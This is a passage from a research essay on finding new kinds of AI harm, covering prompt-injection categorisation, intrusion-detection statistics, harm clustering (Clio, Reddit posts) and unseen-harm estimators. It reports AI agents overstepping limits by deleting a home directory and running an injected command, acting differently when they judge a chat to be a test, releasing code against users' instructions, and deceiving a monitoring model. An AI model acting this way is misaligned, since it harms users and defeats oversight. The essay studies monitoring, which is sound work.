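CVE records of prompt injection soon followed. One from April 2023, for a flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building software on language models, used the general label for injection flaws. Another, from 2024, for a flaw in a library that writes database queries, used the label "code injection" because an attacker could exploit the flaw to run code. Both labels were reasonable, but they also covered thousands of older flaws that had nothing to do with language models, so nobody could count prompt injections by counting labels.

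MITRE's *CWE-1427* records that Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian proposed the category on 21 June 2024. A working group on AI commented, and MITRE published the category on 19 November, 26 months after Willison had named prompt injection. Rattray's proposal came 21 months into that period. As with AI risk registries, most of the delay was spent waiting for someone to describe the new kind of flaw in the required form.

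The GitLab flaw in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, published in February 2025, is an early record with the new label. By early August 2026, GCVE listed only 19 such records. That is a small number for such a well-known type of flaw, and it suggests that many cases still have older labels or never received a CVE number.

The delay probably did less harm than its length suggests. By October 2023, the security community OWASP had listed prompt injection among the main risks of language model applications, and engineers could discuss the flaw without a CWE number. The lack of a category mainly hampered counting and automated searches, as it did for delusions linked to chatbots.

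The new category may also have the wrong boundaries. MITRE advises labellers that a prompt that includes text from an untrusted third party, as in the web page example, may need a different category. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine dimensions along which prompt injections differ, and reports that most of the nine benchmarks examined cover only a small part of this variation. A product could therefore score well on a prompt injection benchmark and still be exposed to most forms of the attack.

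Classifying a new flaw under an existing category can also lead people to apply the wrong remedy. MITRE classified prompt injection under command injection and rates cleaning up the user's input as a highly effective defence. Willison at first hoped to fix prompt injection the way SQL injection is fixed, by keeping commands and data separate, but by April 2023 he thought this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

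### Known patterns and unusual activity

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two ways security software can look for attacks. In signature detection, the software searches for patterns that defenders have specified in advance, such as a sequence of bytes from a known virus. This is fast and accurate for known attacks but usually misses new ones.

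Anomaly detection starts from a model of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. If an office computer normally sends out 50 megabytes overnight and one night sends 20 gigabytes, the software raises an alert, but it can't identify the cause, which might be a theft or a backup started by an employee. An attacker can also increase the traffic a little each night until the software classifies large transfers as normal.

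Anomaly detection is meant to catch unknown attacks by flagging unusual traffic. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained why it had rarely worked outside the laboratory. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble its examples than things unlike any of them. A spam filter works because it is trained on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas a detector of new attacks has examples only of normal traffic and has to assume that they cover everything normal. This assumption often fails on real networks, because harmless traffic is extremely varied. Someone then has to investigate each false alarm, and an alert labelled only "unusual" gives that person little to go on.

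Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, provides a recent test. Zaro took recorded network traffic containing six families of attack, trained each detector on five of them, and measured how much of the sixth it caught. Every detector was set to flag about 1% of harmless traffic. Two further detectors learned only from normal traffic. The table gives the percentage of attack traffic caught, averaged over the six families for unseen attacks:

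| Detector | Known attacks | Unseen families | Unseen families, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 100.0 | 76.2 | 83.3 |
| XGBoost (trees that correct one another) | 100.0 | 40.2 | 71.0 |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Transformer | 99.9 | 22.8 | Not tested |
| Isolation forest, normal traffic only | – | 10.5 | Not tested |
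| Autoencoder, normal traffic only | – | 4.6 | Not tested |

These results mostly support Sommer and Paxson. The only unseen attack family that all four trained detectors caught floods a server with traffic from many computers. It probably resembled a simpler flooding attack that was still in the training data. The detectors that had learned only what normal traffic looks like did worst. So much harmless traffic is unusual that most attacks did not rank among the most unusual 1%.

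The random forest's 76% is the best evidence on the other side and too high to dismiss, but it depended heavily on which traffic the detector was trained on. In two of five runs, the detector caught over 80% of unseen port scans, in which an attacker checks a computer for ways in, but in the other three it caught about a quarter. The "unseen" families were also well-known attacks on the same network, so a truly new kind of attack might well be harder to catch.

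*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) also reports that detectors perform much worse on new classes of attack. Its training method improved detection of new classes by 0.06 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a detector can score well on this scale and still miss most of the traffic from new attacks. In Zaro's test, XGBoost scored 0.966 for unseen families but caught only 40% of their traffic.

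Language models might do better, since they have learned a great deal about attacks before being given any examples. In *Jev-IDS* (2026), Google's Gemini caught 69% of novel attacks without any labelled examples. But Gemini's training data probably described these kinds of attack, in which case they were new only to the experiment. A random forest in the same study caught every novel attack in one setting, but only about 60% of all its alerts were correct. That percentage would be much lower in a real network, where attacks are far rarer than in most test data.

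### Eighteen real alerts among a thousand

Suppose a company's network handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, 20 of which are attacks. A detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions. It therefore catches 18 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms:

precision = (20 × 0.9) / (20 × 0.9 + 999,980 × 0.001) = 18 / 1,018 ≈ 1.8%

More than 98% of the alerts are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless sessions. People tend to overlook how rare attacks are when they judge such a detector, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy, which gives Axelsson's paper its title. In Axelsson's example, 20 out of a million records come from intrusions, and only about 2% of alerts are real even if the detector misses nothing.

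Detecting every attack would add only two real alerts to the 1,018, but cutting the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave about 10 false alarms and 18 real ones, so nearly two thirds of alerts would be correct. Axelsson thought operators would soon stop trusting a system even if only half its alarms were false. At the 1% false alarm rate in Zaro's experiment, the same network would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day.

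By this calculation, false alarms cause the most trouble when defenders search for new kinds of attack. Defenders can refine a signature until it almost never matches harmless traffic, but they can't narrow "unusual" in this way without deciding what kind of unusual activity matters. New kinds of attack are also rarer than attacks in general. If only one of the day's 20 attacks were of a new kind, an analyst would have to recognise it among more than a thousand alerts.

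### How defenders cope with false alarms

Checking 1,018 alerts for five minutes each would take 85 hours, so security teams begin with triage. They discard alerts with a known harmless cause and rank the rest by potential damage, but an unfamiliar attack may look minor at first. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident investigators, advises companies to treat even low-level alerts as urgent. Criminals who specialise in breaking in now often pass their access to a second group, and the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

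Teams also correlate alerts, looking for several weak indications that point to the same person or machine. Suppose that two detectors each catch 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless sessions, and that their errors are independent. If analysts look only at sessions that both flag, they see

- 20 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 16 real attacks
- 999,980 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1 false alarm

If the detectors' errors are independent, requiring both to fire removes two real alerts and almost all of the false ones. In practice, errors are rarely independent. An engineer who does emergency repairs at 3 a.m. may set off both detectors by logging in at an odd hour and copying a lot of data. If one in ten false alarms from one detector also set off the other, there would be about 100 false alarms alongside the 16 real alerts, which is still far fewer than 1,000.

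Decoys raise the base rate of attacks among the events that defenders examine. Defenders set up a server, an account or a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any activity there is suspect. If two intruders and three confused employees open a decoy file in a year, 40% of its alerts come from intruders. Decoys suit unknown attacks because defenders do not need to know how the intruders got in or what they wanted.

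In the 1980s, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, investigated a 75-cent discrepancy in the charges for computer time and found that an intruder was using the system. He then created decoy files about an invented military network to keep the intruder connected long enough to trace. Decoys are weak on recall because they miss any intruder who never touches one, and nobody knows how many such intruders there are.

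Finally, organisations share what they find. A company hit by a new attack can publish the attacker's internet addresses or a digital fingerprint of the malicious file, which other companies can then add to their own catalogues. This exchange is less developed for attacks on AI systems. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI gives attackers techniques that do not fit the existing categories of threat information. They found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the website of the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project that collects flaws in AI systems.

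### How the exploits of 2025 came to light

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor releases a patch. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 of them in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released.

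Most zero-days are new cases of known kinds of flaw. Charrier and colleagues found that about 35% involved errors in handling memory, and many others were injection flaws or ways to bypass a login. CWE has listed all of these kinds for years. Cybersecurity's success in finding zero-days is therefore only limited evidence that it can find new kinds of attack.

The review does not say how defenders found each of the 90 zero-days, but several of its cases involved a tip or some trace of the attack. Between July 2024 and February 2025, someone uploaded suspicious image files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. Following a lead from Meta, Google's analysts found that the images exploited a flaw in Samsung phones. In another case, the analysts obtained a set of tools for attacking a SonicWall network device and found a zero-day exploit among them. In a third, criminals emailed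 executives in September 2025 to say they had stolen data from their companies' Oracle software, which the criminals had been exploiting since at least 9 August.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did so in 14%, usually to demand money. These figures cover all the intrusions Mandiant investigated, whether or not they involved an unknown flaw. The 52% also includes intrusions found through ordinary signature alerts or by observant employees, so it is not a success rate for anomaly detection.

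Intrusions that look like normal work last longest. The median intrusion in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans working remote technology jobs under false identities. These workers have real accounts and do real work, so there may be no break-in to detect. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they noticed something wrong, they could no longer see how it had begun.

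Charrier and colleagues found 14 zero-days in routers and similar devices, but they also believe this count is too low because many of these devices cannot run standard detection software. A low count may mean that attackers rarely target a type of device or that nobody is monitoring it. Similarly, if an AI incident database contains few examples of a harm that the press rarely covers, the harm may be rare or it may be underreported.

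### Harm without an intruder

Some of these practices carry over to AI directly. AI monitors could give an odd event a number and a plain description before deciding what kind of event it is, as CVE does. They could also accept proposals for new categories from anyone, as MITRE did with Rattray's. The AI Incident Database already numbers incidents, but only after its editors decide that they meet its criteria.

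Decoys seem especially promising for AI agents. A developer could leave a fake password where an agent works and give it no task that requires the password. If the agent used it, the developer would know that the agent had gone beyond its instructions, even if nobody had anticipated why. A decoy website available during testing might have caught the Anthropic model that filed visa applications, without involving the State Department. However, capable models may learn to recognise decoys, so an untouched decoy would be weak evidence of good behaviour.

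The base-rate calculation also applies to AI monitoring, where a much larger share of alerts would be right for familiar harms than for new ones. OpenAI reports that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency, or 700 in a million. A detector with the same error rates as before would correctly flag 630 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 39% of its alerts would be right. For a new harm that affected 20 users in a million, the share would again be 1.8%. Someone would also have to read the alerts, which raises staffing and privacy questions that monitoring a corporate network does not.

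Cybersecurity differs from AI risk monitoring most in that a security team knows, at least in principle, who is allowed to do what. Once analysts understand an intrusion, they rarely disagree about whether it was one. There is often no comparable rule for identifying AI harms. Chang and colleagues note that the same instruction can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another, depending on what the user wants and what the system's policies allow. A conversation in which a chatbot agrees with a user's suspicions about his neighbours is even harder to judge, because the suspicions may be true. The user has a valid account, the chatbot is working, and neither is hiding anything.

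Sharing is harder for a similar reason. Companies can instantly compare the fingerprints of a malicious file, but harmful conversations rarely contain the same words, so investigators have to group them by meaning. They also cannot share private conversations as freely as a list of internet addresses.

Anomaly detection does worst when harm comes from normal use. The booking assistants that filled a city's clinics would look ordinary to the companies that ran them. A decoy would not help either, because the assistants never went anywhere they were not supposed to. The unusual pattern would be in the clinics' records, where late cancellations might triple. Software monitoring those records could detect the increase without any information about AI, much as Stoll's 75-cent discrepancy turned up in the accounts. But it would have to compare each month with a fixed period before the assistants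 arrived. If it kept updating its baseline while the assistants spread slowly over two years, it might never raise an alert.

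## Can new kinds of AI harm be found without fixed categories?

People write incident reports in ordinary language, which gives software more usable information than network traffic does. Software can compare the reports' meanings, group unfamiliar ones that are similar, and suggest a name for what they have in common. Researchers and AI companies have tried versions of this on millions of public posts and private conversations.

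### Seven invented reports

An ordinary classifier has to put every report into one of its categories. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) describes classifiers that can also reject a text as unknown.

The simplest way to do this is to let the classifier abstain. Classifiers usually give each category a probability, and a developer can have one answer "unknown" whenever the highest probability is below, say, 60%. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) lists such thresholds among the common methods for text.

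However, the probabilities cover only the listed categories and must add up to 100%. A report about a museum robot that will speak only Latin might score 90% for "malfunction", even though it resembles no malfunction on file, because it resembles fraud even less.

A distance threshold avoids this problem. A language model turns each report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that reports with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software averages the embeddings of past reports in each category to find that category's centre, then measures how far a new report lies from each centre. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (2020) treats each known category as a ball around its centre and classifies a text as unknown if it lies outside every ball.

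Some categories are more varied than others, so each needs its own limit. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which applies the method to drones' radio signals, uses this rule:

limit = average distance + 3 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the distances vary. If past malfunctions lie 1.5 from their centre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit is 2.4. Here is how the rule might sort seven invented reports:

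| Report | Nearest category | Distance | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller with my son's voice asked for bail money | Fraud | 0.8 | 2.0 | Fraud |
| The chatbot cited a court case that doesn't exist | False information | 1.1 | 1.5 | False information |
| My assistant books four appointments and cancels three | Malfunction | 2.9 | 2.4 | Unknown |
| AI assistants fill our clinic's calendar, but the waiting room is half empty | Malfunction | 3.1 | 2.4 | Unknown |
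| Our dentist gets thirty cancellations from booking assistants every night | Malfunction | 3.0 | 2.4 | Unknown |
| The booking app had no slots, so I waited nine weeks | Malfunction | 2.2 | 2.4 | Malfunction |
| The museum's guide robot will speak only Latin | Malfunction | 2.7 | 2.4 | Unknown |

The software then compares the four unknown reports with one another. The three about appointments lie close together and far from the one about the robot, so a clustering method groups them and leaves the robot report on its own. A language model reads the grouped reports and proposes a name, such as "AI assistants reserve and cancel appointments in bulk". A person should still read the original reports, because a vaguer name like "appointment problems" might lead an editor to blame the clinics.

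Clustering also helps with false alarms. *Informed Decision-Making through Advancements in Open Set Recognition and Unknown Sample Detection* (2024) sets each limit at the 99th percentile of distance, so about one ordinary report in 100 falls outside it. A database that received 1,000 ordinary reports a month would wrongly reject about ten, more than the three reports about appointments. But most of those ten would be odd in different ways, so they would not form a group.

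The method can correct some of its own mistakes. The report of a nine-week wait was filed under malfunctions because it fell just inside that category's limit, but once the new group exists, the software can compare every old report with the group's centre and find the misfiled one. It can do little with a report that says only that the clinic was always full, because that report would be grouped with complaints about a shortage of doctors. As with the clusters of drug reports, a group shows that reports are alike but doesn't show that AI caused the harm.

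### From 5.7 million posts to 47 subcategories

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, went further and started with no list of harms at all. They had a language model build one from posts on Reddit, a site made up of forums on particular subjects:

1. They chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, and collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 through June 2026.
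2. The model kept 575,000 posts that seemed to describe harm or distress connected with AI.
3. It summarised each post and extracted short concepts, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement". This produced 1.6 million concepts.
4. It merged similar concepts in batches of 200, and then merged the results again, which left 43,000.
5. The researchers ranked these by the number of posts behind them and gave the top 20,000 to the model in a single prompt. It arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
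6. The model sorted the posts into the finished categories, and could give a post more than one label.

All this cost $3,515 in computing, or about $200 for each month of posts, so a government agency or a charity could afford to repeat it.

The filter in the second step had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.70, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept were probably not about AI harm. Rowe and colleagues accepted this because they did not want to lose unusual descriptions of harm.

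The recall figure is less reassuring than it looks. To calculate it, two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected. The published figures imply that 35 of the kept posts were right and one of the rejected posts was wrong, and 35 / 36 is 0.97. But the model rejected nine times as many posts as it kept. If it wrongly rejected one in 50 throughout, then

- relevant posts kept ≈ 575,000 × 0.70 ≈ 400,000
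- relevant posts missed ≈ 5.2 million × 0.02 ≈ 100,000
- recall ≈ 400,000 / 500,000 = 0.80

A single mistake is too little evidence for a firm estimate, so the true figure could be well above or below 0.80. A model is most likely to miss the posts that matter most here, because it may not detect a harm unlike any of the examples its developers used to write the prompt.

### What the posts added

Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The categories fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered eight, and did not cover three: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. The partly covered subdomains included multi-agent risks, the one that best fits the booking assistants.

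The Reddit categories were more detailed elsewhere. They divided privacy harms into four kinds: leaks of personal information, leaks of business secrets, training on people's data without consent, and surveillance. Another category, with 34,023 posts, covered pay and dispatch algorithms that treated delivery drivers and other gig workers unfairly. Office workers complained that managers who didn't understand what AI tools could do had ordered them to use the tools and left them to correct the results.

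Another subcategory covers AI agents that take drastic actions nobody approved. One agent deleted a user's whole home directory while the user was away. A coding agent tried to fix an error by running a malicious command in the error message, which let a hacker into the user's computer. Posts about such agents rose steeply in early 2026.

The most distinctive harm was grief over losing an AI companion, which accounted for 8,477 posts, about 1.5% of the total. Posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Some users wrote as if mourning a friend, while others rejected the idea of an AI friend and said they simply missed the old model's tone and wanted a choice.

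Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this harm in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. An MIT classifier would probably have filed these posts under "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers emotional dependence but does not indicate that withdrawing a product can cause harm. This distinction matters because a company can respond to this grief with advance notice, a gradual shutdown and a way to export old chats. Some specialists already knew of the risk, since earlier research had warned that users of companion apps might suffer when the service changed.

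### Months or days?

Rowe and colleagues write that their method "compresses harm-detection timelines from months to days". Their main evidence is that posts about lost companions rose within days of each product change. This shows that Reddit users complained quickly, which is necessary for fast detection, but not that the method detected the harm quickly.

The researchers analysed all 18 months of posts together, using a version of the model from August 2026. By then the first wave of grief was a year old, and the model could build the category from posts in both waves. They don't say when their software would first have proposed the category, and they don't compare any detection date with the date of an incident database entry. The claim is plausible for tracking an existing category, because new posts can be sorted as they arrive, but it remains untested for discovering a new one.

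Companion grief would also be a poor example of clustering providing early warning. OpenAI briefly brought GPT-4o back after users protested, so the company evidently learned of the problem without clustering.

A fair test would give the software only the posts available at the end of July 2025, add later posts a week at a time, and record when a category for grief appeared. The researchers could then look up the first matching entry in the AI Incident Database. They have already spent $68 on a separate run over 12 months of posts, so comparing its categories with the final ones would be an easy start.

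The ranking in the fifth step is a bigger obstacle to early discovery. A new harm has few posts at first, and the researchers discarded the 23,000 concepts with the fewest posts because the model could process only a limited amount of text at once. They found posts about the topics missing from their categories, but too few to form a category. This matters little for environmental harm, which the MIT taxonomy already lists, but no one would notice the loss of a rare harm that no taxonomy lists.

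This seems fixable. Two more prompts of the same size could have covered the discarded concepts. Software could also rank concepts by how fast they are growing, or pick out those that resemble nothing in the previous month's list. Researchers could cluster the 21,629 posts in "Other" again.

The method misses some harms before any ranking takes place. Its filter excluded posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool, so it would leave out a patient's complaint about a full clinic. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and more than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. The method is therefore best at finding harms that people experience themselves and can trace to a product.

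### Clustering private conversations

AI companies hold their users' conversations with AI, so they do not have to wait for users to post about them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. A language model identifies each conversation's topic, and software groups conversations with similar topics. The model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

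Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The model leaves private details out of its notes on each conversation.
- The software discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
- The model leaves private details out of the group summaries.
- A final check removes any group whose summary still contains them.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size, and studies how private information can leak from the summaries despite these steps. Tamkin and colleagues had audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the groups.

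The minimum size protects users, but it would also remove from the results a new harm that had affected only 20 people. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off both the minimum and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Maximising privacy conflicts to some extent with noticing something new.

These investigations found abuse that was not visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a network producing spam, which Anthropic banned. Staff also found accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude.

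Clio also revealed gaps in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning conversations were, then looked for groups where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

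All of this was useful, but most of it concerned conduct that Anthropic's rules already banned. Staff also used Clio to look for unknown unknowns after Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections. The election searches found various harmless uses and some groups of conversations that staff examined more closely. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibit. Tamkin and colleagues report that the computer-use results helped refine safety measures, but they name no new kind of harm. Clio is therefore better evidence that clustering can find hidden cases of known abuse than that it can find new categories of harm.

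Part of the reason may be Clio's clustering method, k-means. It divides the data into a chosen number of groups and puts every conversation in the group with the nearest centre, even if it fits poorly. If a million conversations form 3,000 groups, the average group has more than 300 members, and 20 strange conversations could easily go unnoticed in one of them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A distance threshold before the clustering step might help, though it would also flag many harmless oddities that somebody would have to read.

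A group's title can also hide harm by describing only the topic. One group that Tamkin and colleagues highlighted in December 2024 was about interpreting dreams, consciousness and altered states. The paper gives no sign that these users were unwell. But if a chatbot had been encouraging someone's spiritual delusions, the conversation might well have ended up in that group, and the title would have given an analyst no reason to worry.

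Analysts can reduce this problem by grouping conversations by what the AI did instead of what the user asked about. The forum post *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes using systems like Clio to search usage records for models that secretly work against their users. Reviewers would read the worst examples first. If these looked harmless, they could stop and try again a few months later. Otherwise, they would study why the model had behaved that way and count how often it did. This would save reviewers time, but because the search starts from a named behaviour, it would find unfamiliar forms of scheming more readily than other unfamiliar harms.

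### Searching for surprise

Outsiders have begun a similar search using public posts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected posts from X that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a chat. Each post also had to contain a term related to scheming or a word expressing a reaction such as shock, surprise or fear. Searching for reaction words is a good way to look for behavior that has no established name, because a person who sees an AI agent do something unheard of may not know what to call it but will probably sound surprised.

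The search found 3.39 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420, and a stronger one picked out 895 with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents. In a test on 52 posts, the stronger model agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly more closely than the two reviewers agreed with each other.

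The stronger model also gave each post an "unknown unknown" score. The lowest mark went to behaviour that safety researchers already discuss widely, and the highest to behaviour that challenged their assumptions about how scheming would occur. Any incident database could add such a score with little effort. But here a post still needed at least five points out of nine for scheming, so a different kind of harm would be excluded however novel it was. The model also had instructions to discount posts by users who seemed paranoid or psychotic. That makes sense in a search for scheming, but it could remove first-hand accounts of delusions linked to chatbots.

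Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe three behaviours they had not seen in earlier research on scheming. Some models wrongly concluded that a real conversation was a test and changed their answers accordingly. Coding assistants repeatedly released code after users had told them not to, as if writing code had become a goal in itself. One screenshot appeared to show a model trying to deceive a second model that summarised its reasoning for the user. The researchers could not verify that screenshot, and simple incompetence may explain some of the other cases, so these behaviours are best treated as ideas to test in a laboratory.

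Few of the 698 incidents were in the AI Incident Database. The search on X found 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026, while Atherton counted 109 additions of every kind to the database from February through April. Many of the incidents were minor, and 516 of the 698 had the lowest qualifying score, so the database's editors might reasonably have rejected some of them. But the search also found events that journalists did not cover.

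The project has since become the Loss of Control Observatory, which had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by August, including over 300 in July, according to Eastern Eye. The OECD monitor has a single entry for that surge, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so counting its entries would treat hundreds of incidents as one. The observatory's data is also biased, because most of its cases come from software developers who noticed something odd and posted about it.

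Other projects from 2026 build categories around agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) derives a taxonomy of failures between people and agents from 695 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events and compares them with InjecAgent, a security benchmark. All 1,054 of InjecAgent's cases involve an attacker, so developers who relied on it would not have tested for the 92 failures in the registry that involved no attacker.

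Language models can do some of the searching as well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, which METR found by having an AI agent search documents. But people still notice things that these searches are not set up to find. In September 2026, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that volunteers kept discovering websites where AI agents had gathered, after an earlier report of agents trading test answers on an abandoned German wiki. A search for surprised users would probably have missed the wiki, because no users were present when the agents used it.

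## Can the size of a blind spot be measured?

Searches of posts, conversations and news reports keep turning up unfamiliar harms, but these discoveries do not show how many are left to find. Ecologists have long had the same problem when they trap, say, 1,000 butterflies in a forest and want to know how many species they missed.

### Kinds seen once and kinds seen twice

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a version of this problem while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, because the intercepted messages never contained every element of a code. Good published their solution in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next record belongs to an unseen kind is

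f1 / n

where n is the number of records and f1 is the number of singletons, the kinds that appear exactly once. If 1,000 incident reports include 60 singletons, the chance is about 6%.

This is because, if reports arrive in no particular order, each of the 1,000 was equally likely to arrive last. The last report's kind would have been new only if none of the other 999 shared it, which is true of 60 of the 1,000 reports. The next report therefore has about a 6% chance of being of a new kind.

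The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the total number of kinds. It also uses f2, the number of kinds that appear exactly twice:

total kinds ≥ kinds seen + f1² / (2 × f2)

With 200 kinds seen, of which 60 appear once and 30 appear twice, the minimum is 200 + 3,600 / 60 = 260.

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain this result using Good and Turing's reasoning. The unseen kinds should account for about 6% of future reports. The 60 kinds seen once should also account for about 6%, or 0.1% each, because the 30 kinds seen twice make up 60 of the 1,000 reports. An unseen kind is probably no more common than a kind seen once, so it takes at least 60 unseen kinds to make up 6%. If the unseen kinds are much rarer, there must be many more than 60.

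Common kinds of harm contribute nothing to either formula. A thousand more reports of voice-cloning scams would provide little information about which harms are missing, but would make each unseen kind a smaller share of all reports.

*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) tested Chao1 and many other methods on simulated populations of 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species. Chao1 was among the more accurate methods, but it usually greatly underestimated the number of species when the sample was small or when a few species were common and most were rare. AI incident databases probably have both problems. An underestimate can still be useful as a minimum. *Saved in translation?*, which applies Chao1 to lost medieval literature, treats a reliable lower bound as more valuable than an inaccurate best guess.

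### The risk left when testing stops

Software testers face a similar question when they have found no faults and must decide whether to keep testing. They often use a fuzzer, which feeds a program millions of randomly altered inputs to see whether any crash it. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each path through the program's code as a species and each input as a captured animal.

In the main example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image library for a week. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. A crash would have counted as a new path, so the chance that the next input would cause one was no higher than this, though the library could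 still have had faults.

The estimated total number of paths was less steady. Böhme's figures imply a total of about 6,400 after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. Chao1's estimate of the minimum had therefore been about 1,000 too high after 12 hours.

One likely reason is that this fuzzer keeps inputs that reached new code and alters them further, rather than drawing inputs at random, so the chance of finding a particular fault rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk in such cases. An engineer who relied on them might need to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

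The estimates can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an invented program in which the hundredth run reaches a remote section and touches about 1,000 new pieces of code at once. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability becomes 1,021 / 100, or more than 10, which is impossible. They instead count the runs that contain a singleton, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs, testers who used the standard estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. Incident reports often carry several labels, so anyone who applied Good–Turing to them should count the reports that contain a singleton label rather than the labels themselves.

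### Has anyone tried this on AI incidents?

Nobody appears to have applied Good–Turing or Chao1 to an AI incident database. The closest work concerns tests of AI systems before release. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses similar statistics to estimate what a language model could produce but has not yet, such as theorems it knows.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an AI agent's next session will contain a new type of failure. A developer who checks an ordinary estimate every day, and stops testing as soon as it looks low, may stop during a lucky streak. The method guards against this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance is below, say, 10%. The gambler gains a little from each session without a new type of failure and loses more from each session with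 one. If the chance is actually 10% or higher, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, so reaching that total is good evidence that the chance is below 10%.

The researchers tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They treated these sessions as the full population and drew from them at random, so they knew the true chance of a new kind of failure at every step. That chance fell from about 15% to below 10% over 3,000 sessions. Their upper limit stayed above the true chance at every step in 97.3% of trials, against a target of 95%. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to show that the chance was below 10%.

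The demonstration is careful, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on what counts as a new failure, and that the method does not account for how much damage a failure does. With a 1% chance of an unseen failure, that failure could be a badly formatted file or a deleted hospital database.

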